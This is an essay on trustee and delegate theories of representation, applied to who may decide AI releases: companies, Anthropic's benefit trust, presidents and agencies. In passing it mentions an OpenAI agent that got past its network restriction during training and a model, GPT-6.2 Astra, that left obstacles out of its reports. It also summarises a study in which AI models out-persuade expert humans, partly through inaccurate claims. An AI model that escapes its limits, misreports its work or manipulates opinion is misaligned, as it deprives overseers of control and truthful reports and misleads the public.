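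Release beats delay with the votes of groups A and C, delay beats a ban with the votes of A and B, and a ban beats release with the votes of B and C. Whichever option the delegate chooses, two thirds of the voters would rather have one of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can also determine the result. If the assembly first chooses between release and delay, release wins and then loses to a ban. If it first chooses between delay and a ban, delay wins and then loses to release. A company that wanted to release the model would only have to get the assembly to vote in the second order.

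The delegate can point out that a cycle needs an unusual pattern of opinion. Most people who want a ban would probably prefer a delay to release. If group C did, delay would beat both release and a ban. The delegate could also obey only majorities of more than two thirds. In a cycle among three options, each voter can be on the winning side in at most two of the three votes, so the three majorities can't all be larger than two thirds. If no majority was large enough, there would be no instruction, and the representative would use their own judgment, as *Antifederalist No. 53* allowed.

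Three directors acting as trustees would produce the same cycle as the assembly if they held these three rankings. The problem can arise in any group that votes, so it gives no special reason to prefer a board's judgment.

### People who have not made up their minds

A steward might look for its instructions in opinion polls. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes ordinary polls as collecting instinctive answers to a limited set of options. Someone who has never thought about how fast AI should develop can still pick an answer, and the poll will count it the same as the answer of someone who has thought about it at length.

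The wording of the survey matters too. Of the 60% who wanted a delay in the earlier hypothetical survey, some might have meant a month and others ten years. If the survey had also offered a release to hospitals only, the 60% might have split, leaving the company with no majority to obey.

Revel and Pénigaud go further and argue that a collective will has no definite form apart from the procedure people use to find it. They think polls, and newer AI tools that summarize what many people say, can help a society understand itself, but they warn against using them to make binding decisions.

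One reply is to give people time to make up their minds. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public learns about a question, hears competing arguments and discusses them before answering. The resulting opinions are better informed, but as Revel and Pénigaud note, they are the ones the public would hold if it had done the same, not the ones it holds now. A steward who followed the sample against the wishes of everyone else would be acting rather like a trustee, though it would be relying on the sample's judgment instead of its own.

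The delegate's better reply is that elections have the same faults. A ballot paper offers a short list of candidates, many voters have no firm view of any of them, and a different voting system might elect someone else. The result still binds people because the country settled on the procedure beforehand. So unsettled opinion alone doesn't prove that humanity is unable to give instructions, though people would have to agree on the procedure and the question before anyone saw the answer.

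### Facts that are secret or change quickly

Madison asked whether a representative must obey if "circumstances known to him, but not to his constituents" convince him that obedience would endanger the public. William Smith of South Carolina worried that members from distant states would have to vote before their instructions arrived.

Both problems can be worse with AI. A developer may have to hide a new kind of cyberattack from attackers, and so from the public. Events can also move too fast for a vote. After the OpenAI agent got past its network restriction, the company stopped the training run within a few hours. No parliament could have debated what to do in that time.

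*Antifederalist No. 53* already allowed for facts that voters could not have known, and Rousseau let deputies give their own opinion on matters that voters had not foreseen. But the person who knows the secret also decides whether it would have changed the voters' minds. A company under orders to wait could always claim to know something that would have persuaded people to go ahead. The exception could guard against this by requiring the company to show its evidence to a few legislators sworn to secrecy, and by covering only decisions to stop. The company could then halt a dangerous training run at once, but it could not use a secret to justify a release that the public had forbidden.

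The public can also give instructions in advance. An instruction to stop any training run in which the model gets out of its network, for example, would apply at any hour without a new vote. The public could even limit its binding instructions to a few fixed prohibitions of this kind, such as a ban on releasing any model that gives a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. People can hold a view on such a ban without following each new model. They would decide which risks they refuse to take, and tests would show whether a given model poses them.

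Fixed prohibitions would still leave most decisions to the steward. Somebody has to decide how much help counts as "real help", and no short list could have settled how often GPT-6.2 Astra was allowed to leave obstacles out of its reports. Defenders of the delegate model who settle for fixed prohibitions give up the claim that the represented should decide everything done in their name. They can still claim that a steward may not do certain things to people without their permission, whatever it thinks of the benefits.

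### Opinions that the steward has shaped

The delegate model described so far assumes that people form their wishes first and representatives then respond to them. The political theorist Lisa Disch (2011) doubts this in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*. She discusses research showing that people's preferences depend on the context in which they form them. Many scholars see this as a failing in voters because they expect representatives to respond to existing wishes, but Disch thinks that expectation is mistaken. In her account, representatives help form the wishes and groups they speak for. This can be legitimate if the political system is reflexive, meaning roughly that it keeps giving people chances to question and contest what representatives tell them.

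It can be hard to tell this kind of leadership from manipulation. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch described the people a leader is supposed to help as troubled by something they may not be able to name. Many people are in that position with AI, and the company that names the problem for them may also be selling the solution.

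An AI company can also use its product to persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models do this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, which used ten UK policy issues, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something neutral.

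The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after training against the AI, they still raised agreement by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

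The models seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than the trained debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people largely could not tell them apart.

Talking to the AI also led people to give more money to charity. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and conversations with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

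Of the people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. If the 60% who wanted a delay in the hypothetical survey switched at the AI's rate, only about 31% would still want one. This is close to a worst case, because the company would have to talk to all of them, and some people change their answers even when no one persuades them. But even at the lowest human rate, support for a delay would fall to about 46%, so the company's ability to reach so many people would matter at least as much as its model's skill.

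Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever builds and controls persuasive models can decide which positions those models argue for. A steward that takes instructions from the public could therefore influence what those instructions are, although the researchers did not test whether a company could change people's minds about the company itself. Rousseau was willing to rely on an easily deceived public because mistaken people can learn the truth, but they can't easily do so if they get most of their information from the steward.

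The delegate can reply that most of the effect wears off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So an instruction could require two votes at least five months apart, and persuasion just before the first would have lost much of its effect by the second. This would not stop a company whose chatbot talks to the same people every week, so the delegate would also need a rule against stewards campaigning on their own instructions, and outsiders who could test whether the models favoured one side.

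Trustees have the same problem over a longer period. Burke asked voters to judge him by the opinions they would hold in five years, but he could not talk to each of them every day until then.

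## Three choices hidden in the labels "trustee" and "delegate"

Burke and the defenders of binding instructions disagreed about more than whose judgment a representative should use. Burke wanted a member of Parliament to serve the whole nation, rely on his own judgment and lose his seat rather than change his vote. The delegate, as usually pictured, serves the district that elected him, votes as it wishes and expects to lose his seat if he doesn't. But someone can agree with Burke on one of these points and not the others. For example, a senator might care only about her own state and still refuse to let its voters tell her what would be good for it.

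The political scientist Andrew Rehfeld argued in *Representation Rethought* (2009) that the debate conflates three distinctions. Separating them gives eight types of decision maker instead of two.

### Aims, judgment and responsiveness

Rehfeld distinguishes between a decision maker's aims, source of judgment and responsiveness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, aims concern whether the person seeks the good of everyone or only of some people. The source of judgment is either the person's own view or somebody else's. Responsiveness is how much the prospect of reward or punishment, usually at the next election, changes what the person does.

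The earlier hypothetical release shows how each choice can change while the other two stay the same. A company's new model has passed its tests, but 60% of people surveyed want a delay. One director votes for release. She wants what is best for everyone, relies on her own judgment and would not change her vote to keep her seat.

If only her aim changes, she seeks the good of her own country. She may still vote for release, but perhaps because it gives her country a lead over others. If only her source of judgment changes, she still wants what is best for everyone but accepts the survey's answer, so she votes to delay. She could instead accept the answer of a panel of scientists, relying on someone else's judgment while ignoring the public. If only her responsiveness changes, she still believes release is best but votes to delay because the shareholders would otherwise remove her.

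An outsider who sees the director vote to delay can't tell whether she was following the survey or protecting her seat. The difference matters for improving the decision, because better surveys would help a director who relies on them, while one who fears the shareholders needs a more secure seat.

Being open to sanction is also different from responding to it. Bristol's voters could remove Burke, but the threat changed his votes very little.

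The distinctions are less independent at the extremes. A legislator who always gave way to threats would never act on her own judgment when it differed from the voters' wishes, so it would make little sense to call her self-reliant. Most legislators are in between. They form their own view and usually act on it, but they take more care because they may have to face the voters.

### The eight types

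Rehfeld named a type for each combination. The examples here apply his types to decisions about AI.

| Type | Whose good | Whose judgment | Responsiveness to sanction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkean trustee | All | Own | Less | A director with a secure seat who releases a model because she thinks it will benefit everyone |
| Civil servant | All | Another's | Less | An official with a permanent post who applies safety rules that a legislature wrote |
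| Madisonian lawmaker | All | Own | More | A legislator who forms her own view of an AI bill and knows that voters will judge it |
| Anti-Federalist | All | Another's | More | A legislator who follows voters' orders about the common good and faces recall if she doesn't |
| Volunteer | Part | Own | Less | An unpaid campaigner who decides for himself which AI rules would help illustrators |
| Ambassador | Part | Another's | Less | An envoy who follows his government's orders on an AI treaty out of duty |
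| Professional | Part | Own | More | A lawyer who uses her own expertise for an AI company that can dismiss her |
| Pared-down delegate | Part | Another's | More | A union delegate who votes on an AI agreement as members tell him, because they would replace him otherwise |

The Burkean trustee and the pared-down delegate differ on all three choices, so people who compare only those two can easily miss the other six combinations. The delegate in the hypothetical release is one of the six. A director who obeys a worldwide survey serves everyone and relies on other people's judgment, but the public can't punish her if she stops obeying it. In Rehfeld's terms, she is closest to a civil servant.

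The Anti-Federalists belong with those who seek the good of all, even though they wanted states to control their senators, because voters can give orders about what would be good for the whole country as well as for their town.

### Who has the authority to decide

Rehfeld also argued that the three distinctions leave open who has authority, meaning the right to decide. This allows for what he called instructed trustees and independent delegates, though both terms sound contradictory. A representative would be an instructed trustee if voters with the right to give her orders told her to do whatever she thinks best for the country. She would obey them by using her own judgment. A king who answers to nobody would be an independent delegate if he chose to follow public opinion on every question. His people would have no right to make him do so, and he could stop at any time.

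An AI company that surveyed the world before each release and did what most people wanted would be an independent delegate. The public would get its way but would lack the authority that defenders of binding instructions want it to have, because the company could abandon the surveys as soon as following the results became expensive.

A legislature could create an instructed trustee by passing a law requiring an agency to use its best judgment about which models are safe. The agency might go against public opinion in every case, but the legislature could change the law or take the power back. Someone who cares mainly about authority should therefore prefer the agency to the obliging company, even if the company does what people want more often. This reasoning applies only to people who can vote for the legislature.

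### Whether an unelected steward is a representative

In November 2025 Anderson Cooper of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He had just said that he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he supported regulation. Congress had not required safety testing of commercial AI, so it was largely up to the companies to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

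More than 60 political allies of President Donald Trump made a harsher version of Cooper's point in a May 2026 letter to him. They objected to "unelected elites" who "experiment on the public without safeguards or accountability", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Their complaint combines what Pitkin called authorization and accountability.

Authorization and accountability can exist separately. A judge appointed for life has authorization but little to fear from the public. A company that has to pay for the damage it causes is accountable in a limited way, though the public never chose it. A government could therefore make AI companies more accountable without giving them any authority to act for humanity. Pitkin also thought neither idea provides a standard for how well a representative behaves. For example, an elected president of an AI company could still make bad decisions.

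AI companies already face some other kinds of accountability. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) identified seven ways to constrain powerful international bodies, several of which need no election. Investors and consumers can apply pressure through markets, courts can impose penalties, and fear of a bad reputation can limit what an organization does. But markets give the most influence to people with money to spend or invest. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses at the time of the CBS interview, so a hospital patient or farmer affected by one of its models would have had much less influence over the company than a bank that used Claude.

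In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin argues that a person becomes an informal representative when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, even if the group hasn't authorized them and can't hold them accountable. Salkin's example is Booker T. Washington, whom Theodore Roosevelt and several other audiences treated as speaking for Black Americans, who had not elected him. This status applies only to a particular audience and context, so someone can represent a group in one meeting and not in the next.

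By this test, an AI company sometimes represents the public and sometimes doesn't. A senator who asks a chief executive whether a model could help make a weapon is consulting an expert. If she asks what risk the public would accept and relies on his answer, she is treating him as the public's representative. Salkin's paper "Writers Are Not Congressmen" similarly distinguishes experts who speak about a group from people who speak for it. Audiences often treat the experts as if they spoke for the group, according to Stanford's account of the paper.

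Salkin still thinks the group's authorization matters. It gives a representative more discretion, and only a representative who has it can make concessions for the group. In an 1895 speech in Atlanta, Washington appeared to accept segregation for the time being in return for economic progress. On Salkin's account, being treated as a spokesman did not give him the power to concede anything for other Black Americans.

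Suppose an AI company decides that faster medical research is worth a small risk of disaster. The company may be able to take that risk, but it can't say that humanity has accepted it. Even a perfect understanding of what people wanted would not give the company their permission.

Salkin also says that experts should sometimes defer to the people they speak for. The presumption in favour of deference is strong when a group was oppressed by people who justified it by calling the group incapable of governing itself. An outsider can overcome the presumption only if it has the group's authorization and stays in active conversation with its members. Many formerly colonized peoples have suffered this kind of oppression. An American company that claimed to speak for them would have a duty to defer that it might not have towards Americans, even if it knew more about AI than either group.

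Her account covers only part of an AI steward's power. Informal representatives influence what an audience believes about a group, so Washington would have lost that influence if people had stopped listening to him. But a company that controls a model can release it even if nobody regards the company as humanity's representative.

Rehfeld answers that any decision maker, not just an elected representative, faces the conflict between what is just and what people prefer. His three distinctions apply to all of them. If a bus driver collapses and a passenger takes the wheel, she has to decide whether to go where the other passengers want or to the nearest hospital, even though nobody elected her.

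An AI company can't avoid the trustee and delegate question by admitting, as Amodei did, that nobody elected it. A good answer to the question doesn't give the company a right to be in charge either. The company may use its power well and still have to give it up when someone else can take over.

### Placing four AI stewards

To place an AI steward among Rehfeld's types, we also have to decide who counts as "all" and who can impose the sanctions. For a member of a national legislature, the answers are usually the nation and its voters. Several AI stewards claim to act for humanity, so in their case "all" has to mean humanity, which can't sanction them.

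A company board that answers to investors is closest to a professional. The directors use their own judgment, but the shareholders can replace them, and they have most reason to pursue the shareholders' good. The directors of a public benefit corporation must also consider society. If they sincerely put everyone's good first, they resemble Madisonian lawmakers, except that they answer to investors rather than the public. Investors would reward them for serving humanity only when it was also good for the company.

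There is some evidence that commercial pressure affects even companies that take safety seriously. Amodei has said that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work makes this harder. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that the company constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". Both remarks suggest that good aims alone would not stop a board from responding to investors, though neither shows that investors changed a particular decision.

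A governing trust that investors can't control is closest to a Burkean trustee. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, and the public doesn't elect them. They are supposed to serve humanity and must judge for themselves what that means. The terms of the trust bind them as legal trustees, but a purpose this broad gives them little guidance on whether to support a particular release.

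The trust's members may be less independent in practice. They would be Burkean trustees only if they resisted the kind of pressure that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, and nobody can know whether they would until they face it.

An elected president who claims wide discretion is harder to classify. On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, Axios, 2026). The same day, he said that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies (*Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*, Scripps News). He also said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's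 more advanced models (*Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, AP, 2026).

Trump was claiming to rely on his own judgment, which was consistent with his administration's earlier conduct. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) had described the administration as shaping the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Trump's stated aim was for the United States to stay ahead of China and everyone else, which serves all Americans but only part of humanity.

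His responsiveness is the least certain part of the classification. The Constitution bars him from being elected president again, and he refused new guardrails four months after his allies had asked for mandatory testing and government approval before release. But those allies could not remove him, and he may have been responding to other supporters who wanted fewer rules. If he was less responsive, which seems more likely, he is closest to a "volunteer". Someone who counted only Americans as "all" would instead call him a Burkean trustee.

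Unlike the members of Anthropic's trust, Trump was authorized by voters, though only American ones. But electing a president doesn't show that voters want his intelligence to replace other safeguards. If the safeguard is his ability, it also ends with his term, and his successor may not be as able.

An agency that applies a statute is closest to a civil servant. Suppose Congress did what Trump's allies asked and required government approval for dangerous models, with a ban on any that gave a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. The agency's officials would use their own expertise to test each model, but Congress would have decided which risks were unacceptable. If the officials' jobs were secure, an unpopular decision would do them little harm.

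This ban would be one country's law, but it would protect people everywhere, so the officials would be serving the good of all. A law requiring them to keep the best models from foreign buyers would have them serve only their own country, more like ambassadors. If the president could dismiss them for decisions he disliked, they would become more responsive to sanction, but they would be responding to the president's wishes and not directly to the public's.

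The wording of the statute matters as much as the officials' independence. If Congress banned only models that posed an "unreasonable risk", the officials would have to decide how much risk was reasonable, so they would be acting largely as Burkean trustees even while following Congress's instructions.

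## The objection that trusteeship treats humanity as a ward

Legal trustees and officials who apply a statute both work under terms that somebody else wrote. In *Public and Private Fiduciaries* (2024), the law professor Kate Jackson compares Congress to the person who creates a trust, since both leave written instructions and neither is available afterwards to explain them. AI companies that say they hold their technology for humanity also use the language of trusts, but it is harder to say who set their terms. Critics of trusteeship also object, more basically, that anyone who decides for capable adults without giving them a say is treating them as wards, who need a guardian because they can't manage their own affairs.

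### Trustees, agents and guardians

Suppose a woman leaves money for her grandson's education and names her lawyer as trustee. If the grandson would rather have a car, the lawyer has to refuse. Jackson explains that courts settle disputes about a trust mainly by asking what its creator intended. As the beneficiary, the grandson has a limited right to information and can sue the trustee for breach of duty, but he can get a court to end the trust only in extraordinary circumstances. The trustee may ask him what he needs, but only to find out how to carry out the creator's wishes.

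An agent, such as an estate agent selling a house, takes orders from the client and can ask for new ones if they are unclear. A political delegate is in roughly the same position. A guardian decides for a person who can't make certain decisions, perhaps because of dementia. Courts are supposed to be slow to conclude that someone can't decide for herself. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can, and an unwise decision isn't enough to prove otherwise.

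The beneficiary of a trust may be capable of managing the money himself. Suppose a grandmother leaves money in trust for her grandson, a forty-year-old accountant who manages other people's money. He can't complain that the trust treats him as a child, because the money was hers and she didn't have to leave him any. An AI company can use this defence only in part. It owns its model and can choose to hold it for other people's benefit. But it doesn't own the hospitals that attackers might use the model against, so it has no similar right to decide what risks those hospitals should run.

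Jackson argues that neither agency nor private trust is a good model for political office. Private law assumes that agents and trustees serve identifiable people whose interests are fairly clear. A public disagrees about what its interests are, so a judge who enforces "the public's interest" as if it were as clear as a private beneficiary's ends up making policy. In the 1950s, for example, an English court struck down free bus travel for older people because it was a gift to them at the expense of other local taxpayers. Voters could have settled whether to provide it.

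Leaders, like judges, can exploit the idea of a single public interest. In *Administration as Democratic Trustee Representation*, Jackson (2024) warns that a leader who claims to embody the people's will can dismiss anyone who disagrees. She argues that no such will exists, because a country of hundreds of millions doesn't act with one mind.

Jackson accepts that some of the law on private trustees also suits public officials, such as the rules against enriching oneself. But those rules don't help with a decision that is good for some people and bad for others. A model that makes legal advice much cheaper helps tenants and harms junior lawyers, and a steward can't resolve that conflict by studying "the benefit of humanity" more carefully.

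### Who created Anthropic's trust, and for whom

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no beneficiaries in the usual sense, so it avoids the problem of identifying them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. All three helped design it as the company's outside lawyers. Its purpose matches the company's, which is to pursue profit while developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. An ordinary private trust could hardly have named humanity as its beneficiary, since Jackson says even a trust for "the community" would be too vague.

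In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic states, "We created our Long-Term Benefit Trust." The company's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments.

In the grandmother's case, the creator of the trust has no further role in running it, but Anthropic and its stockholders have kept a role in theirs. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders that have held enough shares for long enough. A large enough majority of stockholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' agreement, though the required majority grows over time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Zvi Mowshowitz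 (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Morley and colleagues don't mention any right for the public to enforce the trust, so humanity has less power than the grandson, who can sue. The public may not have been able to read the terms either. In early October 2026, before the filing, the pseudonymous forum writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the trust agreement was not public. Charitable trusts give the public somewhat more protection, because state attorneys general can enforce them.

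Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, while the general public has no contract with it and can't demand payment for the harm it suffers. Anthropic has never said that the public is incapable of judging. Company law gives only stockholders the right to elect, remove and sue directors. The trust was meant to make most of the directors answer also to people with no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic (2026) announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, it called the trust "a check" on how the company develops and deploys AI.

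On this account the trust is unlike a guardian because it restrains the company rather than the public. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the trust makes the public worse off, since people are probably safer with directors who answer partly to the trust than with directors who answer only to investors. But if the public's problem is that it can't bargain, the obvious remedy is to give it some bargaining power. The trust instead gives five people the job of considering the public's interests. Anthropic did call the arrangement an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend it to others.

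### The ward argument

The objection to trusteeship has three premises:

1. It is acceptable to decide for people without giving them a say only if they can't judge for themselves.
2. Most adults can judge for themselves.
3. A steward who acts as a pure trustee decides for those adults without giving them a say.

The critic concludes that the steward wrongs people even when the outcome is good. Suppose a woman sells her father's house without asking him, gets an excellent price and moves him into a flat he comes to like. He may be better off, but if he was capable of deciding, he can still object that the house was his to sell.

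Immanuel Kant gave a famous version of the argument in his essay *Theory and Practice* (1793). He imagined a government that treated its subjects as a kind father treats young children, who don't know what is good for them and have to let him decide how they should be happy. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". He thought people had a right to look for happiness in their own way, as long as they left others free to do the same, so he objected even if the father chose well.

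But Kant gives critics of trusteeship only limited support. In the same essay, he restricted the vote to men who were their own masters, which excluded women and servants. He also thought a law was just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would refuse when asked. A steward could apply that test without consulting anyone. Kant's argument therefore counts most against a steward who tries to make people happy in the way the steward thinks best, and much less against one who only stops them from harming each other.

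The American political scientist Robert Dahl used the word "guardianship" for rule by a minority with supposedly superior knowledge and virtue. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that we should presume adults to be the best judges of their own interests unless someone can show otherwise. By his account, guardians would have to know which ends were right, want to pursue them and know how to achieve them. Anthropic looked for similar qualities in its first trustees, whom it chose for their "thoughtfulness, strong character" and deep understanding of AI. Someone could have all these sensible qualities and still not know what risks a nurse in Lagos would accept in return for better medicine.

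Most adults are better placed to decide what Burke called matters of will than to decide technical matters of judgment, so the objection is much stronger when a decision is mainly about will.

The objection, like Burke's argument about the East India Company, applies only to decisions whose effects people can't avoid. A company that raises the price of its chatbot hasn't made its customers wards, because they can use a different chatbot.

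### A sacred trust

The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) used the language of trust to turn capable people into wards. Article 22 dealt with territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost after the First World War. It described the inhabitants as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves", whose well-being was "a sacred trust of civilisation", and called for the League to give their "tutelage" to "advanced nations". The arrangement became known as the mandate system.

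Under Article 22, the wishes of the people in some former Ottoman lands were to be a principal consideration in choosing the country that would supervise them. An American commission went to Syria and Palestine in 1919, collected more than 1,800 petitions and reported strong opposition to French control. In March 1920 a Syrian congress declared independence. The Allies gave France the mandate for Syria the next month, and in July a French army took Damascus.

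These people had served as judges, officers and members of the Ottoman parliament. They were capable of governing, but France had an interest in claiming otherwise. Article 22 required the supervising countries to report to the League every year, but the commission that read the reports could only give advice. The "trust" had no fixed end, and the inhabitants had no vote on when they were ready to govern themselves.

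The comparison is limited because an AI company has not conquered anyone. But the mandates are a warning against letting a trustee decide whether the people it serves can do without it. If an AI company said that the public was not yet ready to decide how fast AI should develop, it would have the same reason France had to keep finding the people it served unready.

### Experts and doctors

Defenders of trusteeship usually begin by saying that experts know more. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know more about political questions but denies that this gives them a right to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. One person might trust an economist on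 how fast AI should replace paid work, while another might trust a trade unionist or a priest.

Estlund's question is easy to adapt to AI companies, which seldom claim to be anyone's boss but release products whose consequences other people live with. A company might be correct that a risk is worth taking, but that doesn't explain why it is entitled to take the risk with other people's lives.

Estlund thinks knowledge matters, and part of his case for democracy is that it tends to make better decisions than chance would. His argument leaves room for experts to advise a public body, or to make technical decisions that the body assigns to them.

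Dahl had earlier made a similar point in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), where he argued that Americans had in effect left the most important decisions to a small group of guardians. Physicists could estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but neither they nor generals had any special ability to say how many deaths a threat of retaliation could justify.

Doctors don't have the last word with a capable patient, which weakens a reply that defenders of trusteeship might make, that we trust doctors with our lives and don't feel like wards. In 1993 a patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital in England, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. He had schizophrenia and the delusion that he had been a great doctor, and a surgeon put his chance of surviving without the operation at about 15%. The High Court found that he understood the choice well enough to make it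 and forbade the hospital to amputate without his consent. He survived with more limited treatment.

Surgeons make many decisions without asking the patient, such as which stitch to use, but they do so within an operation the patient has agreed to. An AI company could defend deciding the technical details of a safety test itself in the same way if the public had agreed to the tests and their purpose.

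The medical comparison also fails because people can't individually refuse the effects of a release. A better comparison is adding fluoride to a town's water. The town can't do this only for the residents who agree, so somebody has to decide for everyone. Dentists may recommend it, but we normally expect a public authority to decide, and residents who dislike the result can campaign against the people in charge. Demanding that everyone consent to a release would therefore be too much, but the ward argument requires only that people have some part in the decision.

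### Consent to a trustee

People can choose a trustee without becoming wards. Someone who gives her savings to a fund manager has decided not to pick her own shares, but she chose the manager, can read the statements and can take her money back. Dahl distinguished between leaving some decisions to experts and giving up final control. Rehfeld's instructed trustees fit this description, since voters have a say in granting them discretion, even if they have no say in each decision.

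Consent to the present stewards is much harder to find. A ChatGPT subscriber has agreed to terms of use, but she hasn't agreed to let OpenAI decide how much risk her town's hospital should run, and she couldn't agree to that for neighbours who don't subscribe.

A steward could claim that people would consent if they understood the choice. This may be true, but a guardian can say it about almost anything, and can tell anyone who objects that they haven't understood. The claim is more believable if the steward tests it with a deliberative poll and accepts the result even if people refuse.

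### Children and future people

Someone who will be born in 2090 can't give an AI company instructions, and neither can a baby. Only people who decide on their behalf can consider their interests. Jackson points out that ordinary legislators do this too, since their choices affect citizens who are not yet born.

This is a good argument for having some trustees, but it doesn't show that they may decide for everyone else, just as a mother's right to choose her child's school doesn't give her the right to choose her neighbour's job.

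The difficult cases are those where adults want something that would harm people who can't object. Suppose most people want a company to release a powerful model immediately, and they would get the benefits while their grandchildren bore the worst risks. A steward who refused would be protecting other people from these adults rather than treating the adults as wards. Burke said he was protecting others in this way when he defended Catholic relief. The ward objection is seriously limited because it doesn't apply to this kind of refusal.

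But future people can't correct a steward who misunderstands them. One company could say they would want faster medical research, while another could say they would want more caution. Living adults also care about their grandchildren and may disagree with a company about what would be good for them. Companies therefore have no special claim to speak for future people, and a separate body that earned nothing from AI releases would be more credible.

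Children who are old enough to talk can at least give their views. According to Jackson, Ethan Leib and David Ponet argue in *Fiduciary Representation and Deliberative Engagement with Children* (2012) that a trustee acting in someone's best interests must talk to them to find out what they need, rather than work it out alone. A ten-year-old may not know whether an AI tutor will improve her reading, but she can say that it makes her feel stupid.

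If a trustee ought to consult children, a steward seems to owe capable adults at least as much. But a right to be consulted is much weaker than a right to decide. A parent can listen carefully to a child and then overrule her because she is a child, but a steward who overruled adults would need a different reason.

### When there is no time to ask

Emergencies give the trustee a stronger case. Doctors can operate on an unconscious patient who needs urgent treatment, and nobody thinks this insults her. Estlund accepts that people can sometimes be under an authority they haven't consented to. In one of his examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. Estlund thinks the passenger is under her authority even if he refuses to accept it, because it would be wrong of him to refuse.

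An AI company that found its model breaking into other organizations' computers could shut the model down on the same grounds, even if millions of customers wanted it to keep running. The company's authority would cover only what the emergency required. Likewise, the flight attendant can tell passengers to carry stretchers but not where to live afterwards, and she has to step aside when the rescue services arrive.

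Very few decisions about AI are emergencies in this sense. A company that has spent years building a model has had time to ask people whether they want it, and the public can agree in advance on what should happen if a model gets out of control.

Companies may reply that they are in a race, and that if a careful company stops to ask the public, a less careful one may get ahead of it. This could well be true, but a race can last for decades, and treating it as an emergency for that long would let the company decide nearly everything. The company would also be partly responsible for the emergency. At most, the race gives a company a reason to act now while it tries to get governments to take over the decision as soon as possible.

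### Trustees whom voters can remove

Jackson rejects the private trust as a model for politics, but she defends political trustees. She thinks their independence can be democratic if citizens have an equal part in choosing them and can remove them. Citizens also need to be free to argue about what is in the public interest, since no official can settle that permanently.

Jackson gives several reasons for wanting trustees. Most people have neither the time nor the desire to form a view on every public question, and they may have no useful instructions on how to stop a pandemic or repel an invasion. A trustee can speak for people too overburdened to speak for themselves, and can ignore the richest and loudest people. Jackson borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey, who said that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches but the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. The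 example works partly because the wearer can go to another shoemaker.

Objections can influence a trustee even between elections. Jackson cites the political theorists David Runciman and Mónica Brito Vieira, who hold that citizens are present in lawmaking if they can object to what their rulers do, because rulers then have to consider those objections when they decide. This is close to Pitkin's view that people's wishes must always be potentially relevant.

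The ward argument therefore mostly fails against a trustee in Burke's position, at least when the people complaining are his voters.

People can object to an AI company's decisions too, but most of those affected cannot vote to remove its directors. Anthropic's trustees stand for re-election every year, but only the trustees themselves vote.

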